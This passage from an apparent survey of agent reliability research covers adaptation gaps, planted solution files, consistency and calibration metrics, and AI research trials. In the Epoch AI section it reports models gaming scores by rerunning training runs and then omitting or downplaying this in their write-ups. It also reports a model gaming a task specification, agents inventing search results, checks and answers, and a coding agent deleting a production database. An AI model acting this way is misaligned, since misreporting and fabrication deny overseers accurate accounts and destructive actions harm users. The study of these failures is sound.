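In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to the task where the agent would come across it, instead of breaking something. In two benchmarks, this was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital jobs such as managing email, it was an extra command described as returning the complete solution. The ranges below cover three models, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

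| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or called it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

A more obvious file name made no difference. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7% of runs.

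Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it, to check whether they had suspected a trap. It found no case of suspicion, and the agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. Usually they never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. This check only covers what the agents wrote down, so it can't completely rule out that training against cheating had made them avoid answer keys. But a short message asking the agent whether anything it had just seen might be relevant raised use of the solution file on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%, which suggests that much of the problem was inattention.

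In the AGNI experiments, by contrast, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 usually recognised the change. These experiments used different models, but also a different kind of surprise. Most of AGNI's changes eventually obstruct the agent, while a solution file blocks nothing and is easy to overlook. A notice of insolvency in a shared inbox is more like the solution file, because the agent can renew the contract without acting on the notice.

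The set-up affected how much the agents ignored. A dedicated file-editing tool raised their success rate but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b's use of the file rose from 11% at low effort to 37% at high effort. Telling the agents to investigate every file before proceeding also helped, and raised the score on the unmodified benchmark from 40.0% to 44.5%. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training the habit into a model, and none worked.

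### What training carries over

Agents may adapt badly because their training rarely required it. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on different mixtures of ordinary and changed tasks. They then evaluated it on Endless Terminals tasks it hadn't seen.

| Training | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
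| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| The same tasks in ordinary and changed versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training improved both scores but widened the adaptation gap from 29 to 46 points. Judged by the gap alone, the untrained model would therefore look better, even though it was worse at everything. Replacing half the ordinary training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks, with almost no loss elsewhere.

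AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the results don't show that the model would cope with other kinds of changes. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from another source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Rewarding a model for appearing to adapt was less useful. One reward scheme gave credit for trying new fixes after a failure and a diagnosis. The model then diagnosed or revised after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but its share of failed commands more than doubled and its success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

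A bigger change is to move the agent to a different environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments, including a simulated web shop, a search engine and a household, and tested them in the others. On average, the models gained 51 and 41 points in the environment they had trained in, and 3.3 and 3.4 points in the others.

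The models had much less trouble with harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. After training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, the larger model's score in the web shop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's learned dependence on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step.

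They also found that training in several environments is a fairly simple remedy. Models trained in one environment after another mostly kept their earlier skills and did about as well as models trained on all five together. For a company, these results imply that an agent's success on harder cases in one system is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

In OpenAgent, a July 2026 study, Lv, Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent's training method affects how well it handles changes to its tools. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, by imitating correct examples and by reinforcement learning, and then changed its tools. The imitation-trained agent often called a tool with a familiar name even when the tool's description now forbade its use. When a tool's reply redirected it to a replacement, it tended to carry on as if the first call had worked. The agent trained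 by reinforcement learning handled both changes much better. Neither agent coped well when the order of two steps was reversed, so that the first tool now required the second tool's output.

Both agents also did badly on tasks that had become impossible, which AGNI leaves out. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the imitation-trained agent answered as if nothing had happened. The other agent usually acknowledged the failure but then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that this agent had learned from its rewards that every problem has an answer. This behavior is worrying for the contract agent, which may face a week when no foundry can deliver and the right action is to tell someone.

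This was easy to fix, at least in a simple test environment. When Lv and colleagues added examples of broken tools, renamed tools and impossible tasks to the imitation training, the refusal rate after a fatal error rose from almost zero to over 97%. But examples of misleading feedback alone left the refusal rate below 2%, and examples of impossible tasks did little for the other problems. An agent may therefore need separate training for each kind of disruption, and a company can't list them all in advance.

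Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on formal planning problems from ten domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains and 0% in two unfamiliar ones. This shows that a model can score highly in familiar domains and still completely fail to transfer to new ones. But the experiment used a single model that had to write a complete plan in one go, and the paper limits its conclusion to that setting, so the result doesn't show that current frontier models have the same problem.

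### ARC-AGI-3 and the case against a lasting barrier

In early 2026, frontier models also did badly in an unfamiliar game. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models on a grid game with hidden rules, unreliable observations and conditions that changed partway through. The best result was 50%, by Gemini 3 Pro on the smallest grid, and no model got above 38% on the largest. Some of the failures were bad luck, because some tiles yield a necessary key only half the time even under the best conditions. The leading model changed with grid size, but with only 50 games per size, gaps of a few percentage points mean little.

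ARC-AGI-3 is a larger test of the same ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from January, describes plans for hundreds of interactive environments that no system has seen before, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and then win efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%.

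Results were very different six months later. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the more favourable harness and 70.3% on the standard one. Systems built outside OpenAI also have this ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the benchmark's annual competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

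These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that novelty is a permanent barrier for language models, because a method that only repeated memorised solutions wouldn't get through games whose rules it had to discover. Developers may well have trained on similar games, which would make the environments less unfamiliar than they look. Even so, the previous section's results from small models, where training barely carried over, are a poor basis for predicting what the best models can do.

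In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a generally sceptical commentator, calls the model impressive but argues that nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real tasks, and the best results where answers can be checked. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were finding faults in the newer model despite its perfect score. Such complaints don't give a failure rate, but they fit Marcus's expectation.

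ARC-AGI-3 and AGNI also test different things. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent is given no rules or goal, so it has every reason to explore. In an AGNI task, everything looks normal, and the agent has to realise that one of its assumptions is no longer true. A model could be excellent at ARC-AGI-3 and mediocre at AGNI. The newest OpenAI model that Singh and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5, so they didn't measure the adaptation gap of GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be much smaller.

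### How much depends on the harness

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points between two harnesses, which is more than the average adaptation gap in any of the three AGNI collections. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. The test cost $19,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness.

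GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, an enormous improvement since March, but the last 37 points of its 99.9% score depended on software that many companies' harnesses may not match. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, therefore somewhat overstates the result by presenting the benchmark as saturated, while The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives the model too little credit. A company that buys the best model but discards its reasoning after every request could lose much of the performance it paid for.

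The same point applies to the bad results. Singh and colleagues ran every model in one harness with at most 32 turns, and a different harness might have narrowed the gap. A company therefore has to run this kind of test on its own agent, in the harness it will use.

### From software tasks to business decisions

Nearly all of these experiments use software tasks or games, with a fixed goal and a test that a computer can score immediately. No agent in them has to weigh a day of stopped production against the risk of a lawsuit. Singh and colleagues change one thing at a time and caution that their results don't establish how agents cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. An agent dealing with a supplier's collapse would face all three. Experiments in simulated businesses, where market conditions shift over months, come closer to that situation.

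Mistakes also had minor consequences in these experiments. An agent that finds nohup blocked can try another command a few seconds later. Much of what the better agents did well was trying something, reading the result and trying again. The contract agent can't always work that way. If it pays a deposit to find out whether the supplier still delivers, and the supplier doesn't, it has already lost the money.

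## Whether agents act consistently and notice their own failures

In one AGNI task, GPT-5.4-mini passed every test on one run and failed them all on another, in the same harness. A company that saw only one of these runs would have trusted or rejected the agent depending on which one it saw. The contract agent's owner therefore needs to know beforehand whether the agent would act the same way on another day and notice when something was going wrong.

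### Success over repeated runs

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. For k attempts at the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces pass^k to τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service requests.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten supplier renewals five times. Agent A always succeeds on the same six and fails on the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of succeeding on each attempt.

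| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 (at least one success in five) | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 (five successes in five) | 60% | 8% |

Agent B is the better choice if a computer can check five attempts and keep a good one. But a contract agent can't sign five versions and see which one works. For that job, Agent A is easier to manage because the company can learn which six renewals it can handle and give the other four to staff.

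If the runs are independent, the chance of succeeding on all k runs of a task is pᵏ, where p is the chance of success on one run. For a whole benchmark, pass^k is the average of pᵏ over the tasks, which can be very different from the average success rate raised to the power k. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet that passed 19.3% of its runs on 87 tasks. Raising 19.3% to the fifth power gives 0.03%, but the agent passed 12 of the 87 tasks, or 13.8%, on all five runs. It passed another 12 only some of the time. The agent was therefore inconsistent on half of the 24 tasks it could do, and a single run isn't enough to tell which ones.

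Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs give the same result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, measure it as

consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A task that the agent fails five times also scores 1, so consistency isn't a measure of quality.

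The study's February preprint used a different formula, which had a mistake in it. For each task, it divided the variance of the results by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the answer from 1. But it used the sample variance, which is K/(K − 1) times the observed variance for K runs. With five runs, any disagreement gave a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the formula raised to 0. The overall score was therefore just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, confirms the mistake, which four readers had spotted.

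With few runs, the corrected formula instead slightly overstates consistency, because an unstable agent sometimes gives the same result five times by luck. Agent B would score 0.04 over a very large number of runs but would average about 0.23 over five.

### How often the same agent gives different results

Newer models still vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, and results varied on 18% of tasks for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. In a test closer to business work, *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents simulated data and asked them whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. An investment firm that ran the agent only once would not see this variation.

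The variation can also affect financial results. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, 35.2% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same model.

Agents also make some mistakes consistently rather than at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four similar prompts. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The strictest measure required a model to succeed on all 16 sampled runs to pass a family, and the gaps between models there were large. If 3% of runs failed at random, a model would pass only 61% of families. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. Running an agent again can reveal the occasional failures but not the repeated ones, because an agent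 that makes the same mistake every time looks consistent.

### Calibration and discrimination

An inconsistent agent would be much less dangerous if it could detect when it was likely to fail, because it could hand those cases to a person. Researchers usually test this by prompting the agent to state its confidence and comparing that with the result.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Rabanser and colleagues sort tasks into groups by confidence, and calculate

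calibration = 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate in each group

with larger groups counting for more. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures:

discrimination = share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence

Ties count as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Other papers call this measure AUROC.

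Suppose two agents each handle ten renewals and get seven right. Agent C reports 70% confidence every time, while Agent D reports 95% for the seven successes and 85% for the three failures.

| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier-based score | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which renewals to check. A company that checked every renewal below 90% confidence would catch all three of Agent D's failures, even though that agent is badly overconfident. The last row is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and result. This measure is meant to combine calibration and discrimination, but here it is nearly the same for both agents. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability, so their results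 can hide the difference that a company would care about.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench has agents change bookings and issue refunds for an airline, and then compares the final database with the correct one. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

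Each agent attempted every task five times. The study also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The dashboard gives these results for the 15 agents:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of results | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
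| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Success kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Success kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their approach varies more between runs.

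Tool failures did surprisingly little damage compared with the large drops in the AGNI experiments, but the faults here were much milder. Retrying usually clears these faults, whereas it never removes the obstacle in an AGNI task. According to the paper's pseudocode, 20% of tool calls hit a fault, and the software then retries up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of faults remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls return a failure to the agent.

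Rewording the instructions caused more trouble for some models. The reworded versions kept all the information but had the typos, abbreviations and missing words of real messages. Most leading models handled them well on τ-bench, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

Calibration clearly improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed flat and fell in some of the newest models. Despite the rise on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers there worked no better for most models than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

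The dashboard's most accurate agent, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, which is close to guessing. If it had reported 80% confidence after every task, its Brier-based score would have been 0.84 instead of 0.81. Three of the four most accurate agents, including this one, would have scored better by repeating their own average success rates. Those rates weren't available to the agents in advance, but a company that has tested its agent knows its rate. Asking the agent for its confidence adds little unless its answers score better than that baseline.

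Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An older model, GPT-4o, rated how severe each violation was, so its ratings are less certain than the success rates. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database.

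### Whether reliability lags behind capability

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. The four newer models added for the final version (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) follow the same pattern. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. None of the 15 models is newer than May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or later models.

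Part of the lag comes from how the study calculates reliability. The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and it can also score well on robustness, which is the success rate under disruption divided by the ordinary success rate. An agent that falls from 17% to 16% scores 0.94. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded only 16.7% of the time and still got 0.69 for overall reliability, while the best got 0.87. Because this range is so narrow, the overall score was bound to rise more slowly than accuracy.

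The ranking also depends on the weights. An agent with 27.6% accuracy and one with 46.7% both score 0.76. Leaving out predictability would put the second-ranked agent first. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective and advise users to look at the individual measures.

The evidence is also narrow. With only 26 airline tasks, each one counts for nearly four percentage points. Each benchmark used a single harness. An earlier version of the harness let agents find GAIA's answers in a file or on websites, and a missing software component made every spreadsheet task fail. The final version fixed both problems but still ran OpenAI's models through an older interface that doesn't preserve their internal reasoning between requests. That kind of difference mattered a lot on ARC-AGI-3.

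In one test, however, a stronger model's main advantage was reliability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, running each case three times. Moving from a model called Luna to a stronger one called Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it cut the share solved in some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%.

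Better models sometimes do become more reliable, and an agent that succeeded on everything would be perfectly consistent, so it is too strong to say that reliability doesn't improve with capability. The narrower finding about discrimination, an agent's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the composite score. A company can't assume that a more accurate agent will be better at this.

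### Confidence before the task is finished

Predicting failure is most useful early, before an agent has spent money or signed anything. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work, rather than whether it was right, gave the best-calibrated estimates.

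In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models difficult research questions and asked for a confidence score at every step. At the end of the task, discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) was good, averaging 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the statistical signals they tried exceeded 0.60, and all of them were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way in.

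One reason is that the agents kept changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when it combined the clues and found the right person. The early scores applied to searches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction.

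Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. This suits research questions, where a wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it, but the contract agent may have paid a deposit before it finishes. The high final score may not hold outside research questions either. An agent can often recognise the right answer to a research question because it fits all the clues, while a refund that breaks the airline's policy may look fine to the agent that issued it.

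Training might produce an earlier warning of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to match their confidence to whether the whole attempt succeeded. It reports that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of failure across the environments it tested. This doesn't contradict the results of Li and colleagues, who tested models without this training. But most companies rent their models and can't train them this way.

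### Where errors enter a run

Records of failed runs can show whether the agent could have noticed the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. Instead of finding Alex in the company chat, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

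Wang and colleagues then analysed 95 failed runs from public collections. In nearly all of them, a team of agents was answering questions that required research. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

In the 88 runs from the main collection, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The most common error, found in 42% of all 95 runs, was making a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out.

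In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Similarly, Engländer and colleagues found that agents ignored complete solutions they had seen.

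Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one and filling in a 38-field form. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators using the same form, but people had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check. Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of that mistake in 59% of these runs. It chose an earlier step than people did in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Some disagreement is expected, since a decisive mistake can come after the error that led to it.

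The runs also came from earlier systems, in collections published in 2025, and some of the failures can't fairly be attributed to the agents. In 26 of the full collection's 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

A bigger problem for interpreting the 88% is that every run in the sample failed. If an agent had noticed and fixed its error, the run might have succeeded and been left out. Wang and colleagues also report that agents responded to a problem in 34 runs but never completely removed the error. The lack of complete fixes is almost true by definition, because the researchers recorded only errors that lasted until the failure. The study therefore can't show how often agents catch their mistakes. It does show that many failures happened even though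 the information needed to avoid them was already available, but contrary evidence is easier to spot when you know how the run ended.

When a response failed, the agent had typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. If the insolvent supplier's ordering portal went offline, for example, the contract agent might email the order instead, while still believing that the firm was trading. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

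### Ambiguous instructions

The instruction causes some of the variation between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each on 19 office tasks. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. The tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model rather than the tools.

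Agents usually called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. They varied more in the details they gave those tools, such as search terms and dates, where similarity averaged 0.69. Similarity in these details averaged 0.52 on vague tasks and 0.72 on clear ones, and the choice of model made no statistically significant difference to the similarity of these details.

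Agents did worse when their choice of tools varied between runs, while variation in the details mostly did no harm. They got 90.2% of tasks right where the sequence of tools was most stable and 61.2% where it was least stable. If the contract agent words an email to a supplier differently in two runs, both versions are probably equally good, but a run that skips the credit check is a warning sign.

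Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps closely. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because even the hard tasks took an average of only three tool calls, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge. The advice to write clearer instructions is better supported, though the evidence comes from only four vague tasks. Clearer instructions also only help with ambiguity that someone can foresee.

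### Agents that declare success too early

Agents can also fail at the last step, when they decide that the work is done. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examined 310 runs in which agents investigated faults in business computer systems. The researchers labelled each run using a list of 14 failure patterns, such as repeating steps, stopping too soon or checking the result incorrectly.

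| Model | Average share of root causes found | Failure patterns per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Gemini-3-Flash, the stronger model, failed in simpler ways than GPT-OSS-120B, which should make its failures easier to diagnose. It often found the right signals but stopped without confirming them. Incorrect checking was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of its earlier work in 24% of runs, while Gemini-3-Flash never did.

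Sebin and colleagues call incorrect checking the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but they list it as "fatal" in one place and as recoverable in another, because it also appears in successful runs. The evidence is a correlation, and a difficult fault could cause both a poor check and a wrong diagnosis. Repeated steps appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, so a monitor that stopped every agent for repeating itself would stop some that would have succeeded. Checking the same reading several times is a sensible way to find out whether a system has recovered. In the AGNI experiments, however, repetition usually meant trying the same blocked command again.

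Their main recommendation is to stop agents from judging their own work and to require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before a run can end. This is sensible, but the evidence has to test the right thing. Wang and colleagues found incorrect checking in 44 of their 95 failed runs, and the underlying errors varied widely. Some agents had approved an invented fact, and others had correctly checked the answer to the wrong question. If the contract agent only has to prove that the supplier received its renewal letter, a delivery receipt will satisfy the check even when the supplier is insolvent, which a search of the insolvency register would reveal.

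## Trials on unsolved problems and paid projects

In most of the tests so far, the researchers knew the right answers in advance. OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release was a large trial in which they did not. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

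No company would keep a customer-service agent that succeeded only one time in ten, but that success rate is impressive in mathematics, partly because the problems are so hard and partly because mathematicians can discard many of the failures with almost no effort.

### Why a low success rate can be acceptable

About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Such code spells out every step of an argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if each step follows from the earlier ones. A person still has to check that the theorem's statement is the intended one, but doesn't have to trust the model that the proof is correct.

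That leaves about 400 papers for specialists to read, which is much slower. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research-level problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Even so, a wrong preprint mostly wastes readers' time, and OpenAI can withdraw it. A mistake by the contract agent is harder to reverse if, for example, it has paid a deposit to an insolvent supplier.

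Attempts are cheap too. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an internal version of it to get new results on ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding them cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per problem. If each of October's 4,000 attempts also cost $200, the batch cost $800,000, or about $2,150 per problem with a result. This is a rough guess, since failed attempts may cost more or less than successful ones.

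The problems behind the 9% figure also didn't all have the same chance of being solved. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying of an earlier wave of results that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". By then, about fifty had been solved and some 600 remained. AI has since solved much harder ones. Still, a mathematician who runs AI on a large batch doesn't need to know in advance which problems it will solve, because the results can be checked afterwards. A company can't wait for that check if it has to sign a contract first.

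The trade-off fits in one line:

value per attempt = p × V − c − k − (1 − p) × f × L

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, V is what a right answer is worth, c is the cost of the attempt and k the cost of checking it. The last term covers wrong answers that get through: f is the share of wrong answers that pass the check, and L is the loss from acting on one. With invented figures:

| | Mathematics problem | Supplier contract |
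|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer (p) | 10% | 90% |
| Value of a right answer (V) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Attempt plus check (c + k) | $200 | $200 |
| Wrong answers that pass the check (f) | none | half |
| Loss from acting on a wrong answer (L) | irrelevant | $200,000 |
| Value per attempt | +$300 | −$5,700 |

The agent that is wrong nine times in ten makes money, and the one that is right nine times in ten loses it.

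When an agent has a low success rate, its answers need a very accurate check. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 problems right, and the check passes all 10 along with a tenth of the 90 wrong answers. The user then has 19 accepted answers, and 9 of them are wrong. If the agent had got 90 right, the same check would have left one wrong answer among 91 accepted answers.

### A training method the models hadn't seen

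Research in machine learning is harder to check than a proof, even when it produces a score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

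On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI adjusted for this. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had done. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better scores. This makes even a useless method look better, because if scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. The researchers had to go through every result to find the reruns.

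Averaging over more runs can remove luck from a score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about training a small image classifier as fast as possible, scored each solution by running it 200 times. Doing this in Epoch AI's test would probably have been far too expensive. The same post reports that Fable also gamed the task's specification, so people still need to check how an agent earned its score, even when the automatic scoring is reliable.

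Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task, which suggests that the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one. This is only one technique in one test, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

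### Research that only an expert can judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the originals to grade the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU time.

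The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to step in only to deal with a bug in the harness and some logistics. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

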